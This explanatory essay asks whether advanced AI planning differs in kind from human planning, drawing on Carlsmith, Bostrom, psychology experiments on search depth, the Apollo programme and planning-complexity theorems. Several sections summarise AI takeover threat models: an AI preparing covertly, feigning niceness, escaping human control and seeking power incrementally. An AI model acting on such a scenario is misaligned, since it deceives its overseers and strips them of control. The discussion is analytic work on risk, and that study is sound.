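# Whether advanced AI planning differs in kind from human planning

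## What would it mean for AI planning to differ in kind from human planning?

Planning means choosing actions by working out their likely consequences before acting. People do it when they book a holiday or run a war, and a chess engine does it when it compares many continuations before moving a piece. Researchers who study AI risk often ask whether a highly capable AI would plan as people do, only better, or so differently that human experience is a poor guide to it. The answer matters because some arguments for catastrophic risk involve an AI that works out the whole job before anyone notices it has started.

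In the strongest form of the contrast, an AI with a distant goal settles the entire route before it acts, from today's first email to a last step decades away. A person with an equally distant goal pursues a promotion, some savings or a few allies, and then sees what those make possible. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes close to this picture in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*. His AI can wait because it does not age, and it optimises over spans that people can hardly treat as planning horizons. But it spends those decades gathering resources, building trust and working its way into power grids, finance and supply chains until people depend on it, which looks much like the person's pursuit of a promotion, savings and allies, only slower.

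So even a vivid statement of the contrast mixes two pictures of planning. Pulling them apart takes some vocabulary.

### One company, and the words for planning it

Suppose Ana, an engineer, wants to start a home battery company. Her *goal* is the outcome she is trying to bring about, such as selling 100,000 batteries a year, ten years from now. Her *plan* is the series of steps she expects to get her there: leave her job in March, have a prototype by autumn, meet investors in January and build a factory the year after. If she carries out those steps whatever she observes, she has a *fixed plan*. If the prototype catches fire and she revises the later steps, she is *replanning*.

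A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation Ana may meet. Hers might be to approach investors if the prototype works, hire a chemist if it fails, and sell to builders instead of households if a rival launches first. Ana could complete a policy before she starts and still respond to events, so "she had it all worked out beforehand" could describe either a fixed plan or a policy. With ten decisions in a row and three possible outcomes after each, a fixed plan contains ten actions, while a full policy has to cover 29,524 situations.

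Ana's *planning horizon* is how far into the future her planning takes consequences into account. Her *search depth* is the number of steps she considers when she looks ahead. (In a board game, a step is one move by one player, called a ply.) She may care a great deal about year ten but have thought through only her next three moves. She covers the rest with a *value estimate*, a judgement of how promising a situation is, which she uses instead of looking ahead to the end. For example, she might judge that a firm with a working prototype, two patents and a year's cash is in good shape more or less whatever comes next.

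The prototype, the patents and the cash are *intermediate advantages*, gains that make later steps easier. Getting them is an *instrumental goal*, one she pursues because it helps her reach another. *Full-horizon planning* would mean working out the whole venture before starting it, while *incremental pursuit* would mean gaining one useful position after another and deciding the next step from there. She can also mix the two, with a rough sketch for the decade and a detailed schedule for the quarter.

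### Three claims that get run together

Someone who believes that AI plans differently from people may be making any of three claims. The *computational claim* is that AI works out the whole task before starting, while people work it out step by step as they go. The *motivational claim* is that AI values intermediate steps only as means, while people come to value them for their own sake. The *strategic claim* is that AI can carry out plans that no human group could devise or follow.

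None of these claims implies the others. A satnav computes the full route before the car leaves, but a passenger with a paper map could have found the same route, so the strategy isn't superhuman. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, grants GPS navigators a limited sort of interest in outcomes because they reroute drivers around traffic. An AI that decides each week's moves in that week could still run a campaign that no ministry could match, if it worked as thousands of copies that share everything they learn and never resign. The strategic claim would then be true and the computational claim false. An office assistant that looks only two steps ahead and stops valuing money once money no longer helps fits only the motivational claim.

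Very large results may not need very long plans. Ngo points out that people took over the planet without anybody strategising across centuries. Many individuals each expanded their own influence a little, with a slightly better tool or a slightly longer expedition. If humans got that far incrementally, then refuting the computational claim would not by itself show that advanced AI is safe.

The part of the motivational claim about humans is better supported than the part about AI. Ngo argues that evolution gave people short-term drives, including a drive towards power itself, which makes it hard to tell how much human ambition comes from reasoning about distant ends. *The AI alignment problem as a consequence of the recursive nature of plans* describes the familiar case of people who work their whole lives for a prestigious profession and a lot of money, get both, and find they are not sure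 why they wanted them.

An AI would not necessarily be free of this attachment. Ngo includes wanting power for its own sake among the ways AI systems might end up seeking influence, and thinks the possibility has had too little attention. The AI researcher Alex Turner, on the site turntrout, describes how it could happen. An AI that wants power for its own sake and an AI that wants it temporarily, to finish an assigned task, both take power-seeking actions, so training that rewards those actions may strengthen either motive. This is a possibility, not a measured result, but it is enough reason not to assume that only people become attached to intermediate advantages.

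The strategic claim is about what plans achieve, not how the planner arrives at them. It covers plans too intricate for people to think of, and plans people could think of but never stick to or coordinate. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt the claim, but they imagine an AI chief executive whose strategy has no short explanation, so that a board could only follow it blindly.

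### Two tests for a difference in kind

"Different in kind" is also ambiguous. Two tests make it precise, but they can give opposite results for the same pair of planners.

Two planners differ in kind under the *gap test* only if no gradual increase in depth, speed, memory or accuracy would turn one into the other. They differ in kind under the *threshold test* if a gradual increase passes a point where a new class of strategies becomes possible.

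The philosopher Mortimer Adler drew a similar distinction, between radical and superficial differences in kind, when arguing that humans differ in kind from other animals (in a text included in The Great Ideas, 2022). A superficial difference in kind rests on an underlying difference of degree with a critical threshold, as when a small change in temperature turns ice into water. Such a difference is enough to pass the threshold test, but only a radical difference passes the gap test. The word "superficial" can mislead, because these differences can still matter in practice, as they do for a lorry that can cross a lake only when it is frozen.

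Ana's factory shows that a difference between two planners can pass the threshold test and fail the gap test. Suppose the factory loses 10 million a year for four years and then earns 25 million a year. If Ana adds up the first five years, the project has lost 15 million and she turns it down. If she adds up six, it has made 10 million and she builds. She does the same sum both times, with one more year in the second. But that year opens up a whole class of projects, the ones that lose money for a long time before they pay, and a rival who adds up only five years will turn down every project with the same pattern of losses and earnings.

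The rival that looks only five years ahead may also build the factory if it can estimate reasonably well what its position will be worth at that point. At the end of year five the project is 15 million down, but the firm owns a working factory that earns 25 million a year. If the rival values that factory at more than 15 million, it will build without having looked at year six. Because good judgement about positions can substitute for deeper search, a threshold that looks sharp when planners differ only in how far ahead they look may blur or disappear once the shallower planner has learnt which positions tend to turn out well.

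The gap test has the opposite weakness, because a difference can pass it without mattering in practice. One program might compute a complete policy, store it and look up each action, while another works out each action afresh. Extra speed or memory would not turn the lookup into fresh deliberation. But if both programs always choose the same action, the distinction is irrelevant to anyone worried about what they will do. The threshold test is therefore more useful for questions about danger, while the gap test is more relevant to whether studies of human planners can reveal much about artificial ones.

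Ngo's account of agency leans towards a difference of degree. It lists six traits of a goal-directed system and treats each as a spectrum. These include planning (considering many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones), coherence (being unified behind the single plan the system judges best) and flexibility (adapting plans as circumstances change). But this is a choice about how to describe agents, and it does not rule out a difference in kind.

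### What the arguments about risk require

The thesis enters the debate about catastrophic risk mostly through the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith. Planning is central to both their arguments, though neither argument requires a complete plan made in advance.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, including "strategizing". Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, paraphrase it as strategic planning, forecasting and analysis that improve the chances of achieving distant goals. Katja Grace, in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, lists its uses as achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. Grace also notes that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. This version of the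 strategic claim describes a difference in degree. An AI that replanned every morning could meet Bostrom's threshold if it did so better than everyone else combined. The "long-term planning agents" that Michael Cohen and co-authors want to regulate also differ from people in degree, because the term means AI that plans over long horizons more effectively than people do.

One passage in Bostrom does sound like the strong contrast. In the takeover scenario that Grace summarises, the AI first prepares covertly. It makes a "robust long term plan", pretends to be nice and, if need be, escapes human control. It acts openly only later. But a robust plan has to survive surprises, which a fixed sequence of actions seldom does. The scenario requires foresight and secrecy, but it leaves open how many of the later steps the AI has worked out in advance.

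*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is more explicit about what counts as planning. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion, and that have two further properties. The first is *agentic planning*, which means the system has objectives, uses a model of the world to plan how to reach them, and carries out those plans. The second is *strategic awareness*, which means the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

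Carlsmith models agentic planning on human planning, using the examples of planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, finding the safest way to cut down a tree, and designing a component for a particle collider. Carlsmith does not assume that an agentic planner has long-term objectives or plans in all circumstances, and accepts that a system can plan agentically to take a single action. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, qualifies as an agentic planner but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. Carlsmith also uses a human standard for strategic awareness, which is that a system should be able to answer questions like what would happen if it had more computing power "about as well as humans can". An argument built on these definitions requires AI that plans roughly as people do and is better at the tasks that bring power,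 but it does not require AI planning to differ in kind from human planning.

In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith sets out what it would take for an AI to try, rationally, to take over the world. Six of the conditions concern its planning and its motives:

- It can search over plans for achieving outcomes, choose between them and execute them.
- Planning of this sort actually drives its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model might be able to plan and still produce a given text without doing so.
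- Its later behaviour is coherent enough that the plan it chooses now gets carried out.
- Its search includes plans for taking over. Someone sent out for coffee does not normally consider world conquest as a way to make sure of it.
- Some part of its motivation is consequentialist, which here means that it chooses actions for the outcomes they bring about, as opposed to following rules, habits or approval.
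- It cares about consequences far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and for the resulting power to be of use.

The coherence requirement comes closest to full-horizon planning but still falls well short of it. Carlsmith rules out an AI that drops its plan for a contradictory priority, as people do when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. An AI that keeps its goal but changes its steps still meets the requirement. The time requirement concerns what the AI cares about and does not specify how many steps it has worked out. How long the horizon must be depends on how fast the AI could gain and use power, and Carlsmith calls the case for expecting a long enough horizon somewhat hazy. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith judges that existing AI agents already satisfy many of the conditions on agency and motivation. The paper expects some commercial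 work, such as helping a company grow over five years, to require fairly long horizons, though many other tasks would not.

Carlsmith also allows for takeovers that begin without a plan for one. An AI might pursue power incrementally, first seeking somewhat more freedom or resources, or better odds of survival, and aiming at control only later. Carlsmith notes that many human bids for power have the same form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of extinction scenarios, likewise includes revision in strategic competence, which it defines as the ability to anticipate other agents' responses, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when first attempts fail.

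Even if the arguments do not rest on complete advance plans, Carlsmith argues that the classic case depends very heavily on the premise that some AIs could take over the world very easily, with near-certain success and by many different routes. This is the strongest form of the strategic claim, and weakening it even a little makes the AI's other motives matter. Carlsmith discusses Bostrom's example of an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If the attempt carried even a one per cent chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed, taking over the world would look like a worse way to make sure of a paperclip.

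## How far ahead do people plan?

Part of the supposed contrast between AI and people is the claim that people rely on incremental pursuit. Psychologists have tested parts of that claim with games, mazes and route puzzles, where they can count the steps. The evidence on what people do over years, alone or in organisations, comes from theory and history.

Researchers can't observe people's planning directly. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, explain that researchers mostly write a program that plans in a particular way, fit it to people's choices and test how well it predicts them. Most of these programs search a tree of possible futures. With K options at each of N steps, the tree contains K^N sequences. Ten options at each of six steps already make a million sequences, so people must be leaving most of the tree out.

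### Counting steps in a board game

The most careful estimate of human search depth comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), which studied a version of four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to line up four wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, far too many to go through.

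The researchers inferred search depth from people's moves. Their program estimates each position's value by adding up weighted counts of features, such as three pieces in a line. It then looks ahead, always extending the line of play that currently seems best for both sides and dropping moves that seem much worse. It sometimes misses a feature, as a distracted person would. The researchers adjusted the program's settings until it played like a given person, then took the length of the best line in its search tree as that person's search depth.

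In games between 40 volunteers, the fitted program predicted about 41 per cent of the moves it had not been fitted to, far above chance. In a separate experiment with ten people, it also tended to search the squares that players looked at. The best fits gave a depth of 4 to 6 plies, or two to three moves by each player.

People searched deeper with practice. Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper search and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. They found the same growth in depth among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. When another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they searched slightly deeper with more time but played no better,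 perhaps because they also overlooked more.

*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the experiment, places these results in an old dispute over whether experts win by looking ahead or by recognising patterns. The two explanations may be compatible. The stronger players were better at remembering the features that matter, which would let them judge more positions in the same time and so look further ahead.

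The growth in depth deserves more trust than the absolute figure. Players themselves report looking less far ahead, and some earlier studies found lower numbers. Errors in the program's value estimates pile up along each line of play, so only the first few moves amount to a concrete plan. The program also stops searching at random, often long after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop when more thought is unlikely to change their minds. With a stopping rule more like that one, the estimates come out lower, though players still search deeper as they improve. (Language models search less deeply than people at the same game, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, but that comparison sets the models' written reasoning against depths inferred from human moves.)

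Classic studies of chess found similar numbers. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and 6.8 to 9.1 at most. The paper also cites evidence that grandmasters look much further ahead, averaging 13.8 moves.

People hardly look ahead when they play a game for the first time. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, tested more than 1,000 people on 121 board games, nearly all new to the players. The program that best matched them looks one step ahead and checks whether a move helps its own side or blocks the opponent. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules of some of the games and judged how likely each was to end in a win or a draw. The one-step program accounted for 81 per cent of the variation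 in their judgements between games, while a version that searched about five steps ahead accounted for 65 per cent.

The one-step program judges a position by playing about six quick games against itself and seeing how they turn out. If people do something similar, they can take the end of a game into account even when they search only one move ahead. A shallow search is therefore poor evidence that someone has a short planning horizon.

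### What people leave out

A planner can shrink the decision tree by cutting off branches that start badly. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. Each box had two buttons, each leading to a different box. Every move brought a win or a loss, and the volunteers tried to maximize their total over a run of two to eight moves. The largest win was always 140, while the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the volunteer's group.

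In the 140 group, people could avoid every large loss without earning less, because an equally good path always went round it. In the 70 group, avoiding large losses reduced earnings, since a move that lost 70 could lead to one that won 140, but the volunteers avoided them anyway. According to the best-fitting model, 40 of the 46 were more likely to abandon a line of thought after a large loss than at other points, and they were no less likely to do so when it cost them money. Ordinary dislike of losses did not explain the pattern. In short sequences, people could overcome the habit and accept an early loss to reach the reward behind it, but they often missed the same opportunity when it lay deeper in a longer sequence.

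This works against projects like Ana's factory. Someone who drops the idea at the first big loss never gets as far as considering the profitable years, however much they care about year ten, while a spreadsheet calculates every year regardless of early losses.

Other shortcuts are more sensible. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an approach called resource rationality, which studies how someone should plan when every step of thought takes time or effort. To test it, psychologists had volunteers plan a three-move route across a web whose points hid wins and losses of 5 or 10. Each step of thought was represented by a mouse click, which revealed a point but meant a three-second wait. About 82 per cent of the volunteers' clicks extended the path that looked best so far, compared with 52 per cent for random clicking. They scored about one point less per round than the best possible strategy would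 have with the same number of clicks.

People also changed how they planned to suit the problem. When the experimenters put the large wins and losses at the end of each path, people tended to follow one path to its end before trying another. When the large amounts came first, people compared the beginnings of the paths.

Eluchans and colleagues also found that people planned no further ahead than they needed to, this time in a phone puzzle. Players had 60 seconds to trace a path through a grid and collect every gem without passing through any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, where players had to think as many as eight gems ahead. The researchers compared people's first attempts with eight programs that looked from one to eight gems ahead. At each level of difficulty, the program that best matched people's attempts looked only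 as far ahead as the puzzle required. The analysis covers only the 65 most persistent of 160 recruits, and success fell as the required depth rose. Even so, people could plan well beyond six steps when they could see the whole puzzle and no opponent could interfere, so "4 to 6" is not a general human limit.

Uncertainty, by contrast, makes people plan less. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) made outcomes less predictable in three ways, and each time people spent less time on their first choice. People also tended to choose as if outcomes were certain, which saves the work of weighing probabilities. *Human planning in stochastic environments*, the preprint of the same study, also reports that estimated search depth fell steadily as unpredictability rose.

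People also simplify the problem before they search it. In experiments by Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers had predicted the answers with a simple formula:

value of a mental picture = how well a plan made with it works in the real maze − number of obstacles it includes

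An obstacle is worth including in a mental picture of the maze only if noticing it improves the plan enough to justify the effort. People's awareness of obstacles broadly followed this rule. In a harder test, 78 people had to remember where obstacles had been, including some that were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. The rule predicted their memory too, even after the researchers accounted for what other people remembered when they had only looked at the same patterns or had followed a trail through the maze without planning.

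How people find a good simplification is less clear. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that people build it as they go. In their account, the imagined movement guides where people look, and they add each relevant object when they come across it.

In one version of the maze experiment, the obstacles vanished before the first move, so people had to plan the entire route at the start. Their awareness of the obstacles followed the same rule. People can therefore plan all the way to the goal when a task is small and doesn't change. For larger tasks, Kuperwajs and colleagues describe two other ways people reduce the planning required. They split the task into subtasks, or they search a few steps ahead and then rely on habit to estimate the value of what follows.

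### Three theories of getting by

All these tasks take seconds or minutes and have clear rules. Three older accounts of decision-making deal with messier problems, and readers often take them to show that human action is incremental by nature.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced *satisficing* in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). A satisficer sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it, rather than looking for the best one. If nothing meets the standard, she lowers it. Ana might interview chemists until she finds one who is good enough. Satisficing is a rule about when to stop looking, and it applies to whole plans as easily as to single steps. Ana could also satisfice while planning the full ten years, by drafting complete plans until one looked good enough.

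Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) describes planning that is much closer to incremental pursuit. Lindblom imagines an official in charge of inflation policy. In practice, the official compares a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, picks one, sees what happens and expects to repeat the process. In theory, the official should rank every relevant value, list every possible policy and work out which serves those values best. Lindblom thought the common practice was often wise, because small changes have more predictable effects and are easier to undo.

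The political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that the method is suitable only in fairly stable conditions, where existing policy works tolerably well and the problems and available means change little. Paul Schulman went further in *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975), arguing that some policies are worth little unless a government commits to them on a large scale from the start. His main example was the American space programme.

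The third account concerns the order in which people think. For *A Cognitive Model of Planning* (1979), Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth asked people to plan a day of errands in an imaginary town while thinking aloud. The planners would settle some small point, notice that two errands were close together, and redraw the whole route around that, rather than start with an outline and fill in the details. The Hayes-Roths called this *opportunistic planning*. This untidy process can still produce a complete plan before the first errand, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people decide their next step only after taking the last one.

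Of the three, only Lindblom's officials clearly plan incrementally, and Lindblom was describing public administration, not human nature.

### Intentions as partial plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that an intention commits a person to an end but leaves many of the steps open, which places it between a complete plan and improvisation. For example, Ana might intend to open a factory in year four without yet knowing where it will be or who will run it. Because of that intention, she has to solve certain problems, such as finding a site in time, and rule out options that don't fit, such as spending the same savings on a house. The intention is also fairly stable, so she doesn't reconsider it every time she has a bad week.

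Bratman's reasons for thinking people need partial plans fit the experiments well. People have limited time to think and can't foresee enough to settle everything at once, yet they have to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. A partial plan lets them settle what others will rely on and postpone the rest.

Partial planning can look like incremental pursuit from outside, since both involve deciding steps along the way. The difference shows when an attractive opportunity unrelated to the goal turns up. Suppose a software firm offers Ana twice her salary in year two. If she is only gathering useful positions, she takes the job and sees what it makes possible. If she has committed to the factory, she turns it down unless it gives her a good reason to reconsider the whole plan. Most people have probably responded in both ways at some point.

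### What Apollo fixed and what it left open

Organisations can keep a commitment for longer than most individuals do. They write plans down, so nobody has to remember them. They give different parts of a problem to specialists, schedule reviews at which they can change course, and replace staff who retire. Scientists began working on the Cassini mission to Saturn in the early 1980s, and it ended in 2017. Before the launch in 1997, navigators had worked out a seven-year route that used the gravity of Venus (twice), Earth and Jupiter. But in 2000 engineers discovered that a radio flaw would lose much of the data from Cassini's lander, so they had to redesign the spacecraft's path around Saturn.

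The Apollo programme had a shorter horizon but required far more invention. When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit to a Moon landing, the United States had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience, and little of the plan existed.

| Question | State of the plan in May 1961 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and deadline | Land a person on the Moon and return them safely by the end of the decade | Neither changed |
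| Way of getting there | Open, with most attention on a giant rocket flying directly to the Moon or a ship assembled in Earth orbit | In July 1962 NASA chose a third idea, a small lander that would leave a mother ship in lunar orbit |
| Testing the rocket | Open, though the engineers' habit was to test one stage at a time | In late 1963 the programme's head, George Mueller, decided to fly the complete rocket from the first test |
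| Cabin design | Early studies only | NASA made major changes after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in January 1967 |
| Order of flights | Open | NASA drew up a seven-step sequence in 1967, then sent Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon in December 1968 without a lander, because the lander was late |
| Exact landing point | Open | In July 1969 Neil Armstrong flew past a field of boulders and set down beyond it |

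The Apollo programme looks very much like one of Bratman's partial plans. Kennedy's commitment set the goal and the deadline, and engineers filled in the steps over the next eight years. The last step was settled during the landing itself, with less than a minute's fuel left. NASA also deliberately built up intermediate advantages. The ten crewed Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966 let astronauts practise meeting and docking with another craft before they had to do it near the Moon.

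Leaving steps open created extra work for NASA. It chose a builder for the main spacecraft in November 1961, eight months before it settled how to reach the Moon. The first version of the craft could not dock with a lander, so NASA needed a second. A planner who could have worked out the route in 1961 would have avoided that work. But the route NASA later chose had few supporters at the time, and a complete plan made that year would probably have included a different rocket.

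The goal of landing on the Moon developed more gradually. In 1959, NASA began paying for the huge engine that later powered the Moon rocket, before the country had decided to land anyone there. In April 1961, with the Soviet Union ahead, Kennedy asked which space contest the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun replied that a landing offered an excellent chance, because the Soviets would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as the ones they had. The long commitment began only after rivalry had provided a motive and the country's existing position had suggested the goal.

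Apollo is a favourable case because it had a clear end point and an enormous budget. NASA's next long-term plan fared worse. In 1969 a government group proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle and eventually a crewed flight to Mars, but President Nixon approved only the shuttle, in 1972. A plan can cover decades even when the organisation behind it has committed itself to very little, so the post-Apollo years were much closer to Lindblom's muddling through.

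"People pursue intermediate advantages incrementally" therefore describes fairly well how individuals and institutions choose most of their steps, especially in large or uncertain tasks, but it poorly describes how they stick to a goal. Ana can turn down a better salary for a factory she hasn't designed, and NASA could spend eight years working toward a landing it did not yet know how to make. Institutions differ from individuals mainly in how long they can pursue a goal and how much of the route they can plan in advance. Comparing an advanced AI only with a volunteer playing a board game would make the gap between human and artificial planning look wider than it is.

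## Can any agent plan a whole task before it begins?

NASA left most of Apollo's steps undecided in 1961, partly because nobody there could have worked them out. A more capable planner would have settled some of them sooner. But some obstacles to planning a whole task in advance come from the task itself, and those would limit an AI too.

### How quickly the possibilities multiply

The decision trees that people cut down so heavily soon grow too large for computers as well. With ten options at each step, ten steps make ten billion sequences, which a computer checking a billion a second would get through in ten seconds. Twenty steps would take it more than 3,000 years. Extra speed helps surprisingly little because each added step multiplies the work by ten, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time.

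Planners can save much of this work when different sequences lead to the same situation. A satnav keeps the fastest route it has found to each junction and drops the slower ones, so its work depends on the number of junctions, which is far smaller than the number of routes. Outside road maps, the number of situations can also be enormous. If a hundred yes-or-no facts describe Ana's battery company (the permit has arrived, the prototype works, the chemist has signed), the company could be in any of about 10^30 situations.

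Uncertainty creates a problem that faster computing can't solve. Suppose the city will let Ana build on only one of two sites, each equally likely, and will choose next spring. A fixed plan that names a site today fails half the time, while the policy "build wherever the city allows" always works. If Ana faces ten such decisions, only one of the 1,024 possible fixed plans will turn out right. A more intelligent planner has no better chance of picking that plan, because the city hasn't chosen the sites yet.

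Ana's policy is also much shorter than a list of everything that might happen, covering all 1,024 sequences of decisions in five words. An agent can therefore have a complete policy before it starts, without thinking about each situation separately, if some short rule works well for the task, but many tasks have no such rule.

### What the theorems prove

Planning can be very hard even when nothing is uncertain. In *classical planning*, the agent knows its starting situation completely, and every action does exactly what it should. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make certain facts true or false. The agent needs a sequence of actions that makes its goal true. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether such a sequence exists is *PSPACE-complete*.

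PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. P is the class that a computer can solve in a moderate amount of time. "Moderate" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in PSPACE, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody had proved that it doesn't when Bylander wrote, and Quanta Magazine (2025) still calls the relationship between P and PSPACE a central question of the field.

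A computer can check whether a very long plan exists without ever storing the whole plan in memory. To find out whether a 1,024-step plan leads from A to B, it tries each possible situation C as a halfway point, checking whether one 512-step plan leads from A to C and another from C to B. It splits each of those checks in the same way, and after ten halvings it is checking single actions. It has to remember only about ten halfway points at a time, but it may have to try an enormous number of them.

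The plan itself can also be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 30 discs, the shortest solution takes over a billion moves, or about 34 years at one move a second. Even a more intelligent planner could not shorten it, although a rule of a few lines generates every move.

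Bylander traces much of the difficulty to actions that undo things. If actions only make facts true, no plan needs more steps than there are facts. Planning is then in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. If actions can also make facts false, planning remains PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The result applies to any method of planning, including the opportunistic kind people used for their errands.

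Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents whose actions have uncertain results. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, looked at what happens when there is no limit on the number of steps. The difficulty depends heavily on what the agent can see:

| What the agent sees as it goes | Number of steps | Difficulty of planning |
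|---|---|---|
| Everything | Limited or unlimited | In P, so a moderate amount of time is enough |
| Nothing, so it needs a fixed plan | Limited | NP-complete, which probably rules out a fast general method |
| Part of the situation | Limited | PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still |
| Part of the situation | Unlimited | Undecidable in general |

An agent that sees its whole situation can choose the best action without remembering how it got there. If it sees only part of the situation, it has to remember what it has observed, because an earlier observation may reveal something about the part it can't see. The number of possible histories then grows exponentially. Planning is easier when the agent sees everything, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis measure a problem's size by its number of situations. For a company with 10^30 possible situations, even a moderate amount of time on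 each would add up to far too much.

Undecidability is the strongest of these results. It means that no program, however fast, can correctly determine for every such problem whether some plan has more than a given chance of success. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that efficient methods probably can't guarantee even a policy close to the best one. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that searching only for small policies makes the finite problem somewhat easier, but still not easy.

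### Why ordinary tasks are often easier

These results all concern the worst case. A method fails a worst-case test if it can't handle a few very hard problems, even if it solves nearly everything people need solved. Bylander accepts methods that handle most cases efficiently as a valid approach when partial or approximate solutions are enough.

Such methods work well on some famous hard problems. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. It belongs to the same family as the NP-complete problems, yet existing tools often solve practical cases or come close. Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P and NP could differ while solvers and neural networks still work fine on the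 problems people care about.

Everyday tasks tend to have many acceptable solutions, parts that don't interfere much with each other, and mistakes that people can undo. Codes are an exception, because their designers deliberately look for hard cases. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow asks what, apart from breaking codes, a fast method for every NP problem would let people do that they can't do already. The theorems probably rule out an efficient planner that always finds a complete plan, but they are weak evidence about whether an AI could find a complete plan for a particular project.

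### A hundred steps in a row

An agent that has found a good plan still has to carry it out. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step works 99 per cent of the time, failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. A fixed plan then succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors before going on. The chance that a given step does lasting damage falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so the task succeeds with probability 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. The difference grows with the length of the task:

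| Steps | Chance of success without repairs | Chance if the agent repairs nine errors in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Repairing nine out of ten errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many, so an agent that does this can attempt a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. An agent that carries out a long plan without checking for errors loses this advantage, however good the plan is.

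The sum optimistically treats errors as equally easy to repair wherever they happen. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions by following links through a database of facts. When the model took the best-looking link each time, it tended to go wrong within the first few steps and rarely recovered. Keeping several promising paths open delayed the first mistake but didn't solve the problem. When the model simulated what lay beyond each link before choosing, it went wrong later and recovered more often.

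The researchers also proved that choosing each step by a score that ignores what comes later can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. In some of these problems, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best plan. Their method looks ahead, commits only to the next action and then plans again, so the agent benefits from foresight without having to follow its first plan to the end.

### When a longer horizon makes decisions worse

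Looking further ahead can worsen an agent's decisions if its model of the world is inaccurate, even with unlimited computing power. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues explained why in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) by separating the horizon over which they scored an agent from the horizon over which it planned.

They set both horizons with a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it comes. A reward three steps away counts for γ³ of its full value. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 gives about 10 steps and γ = 0.99 about 100.

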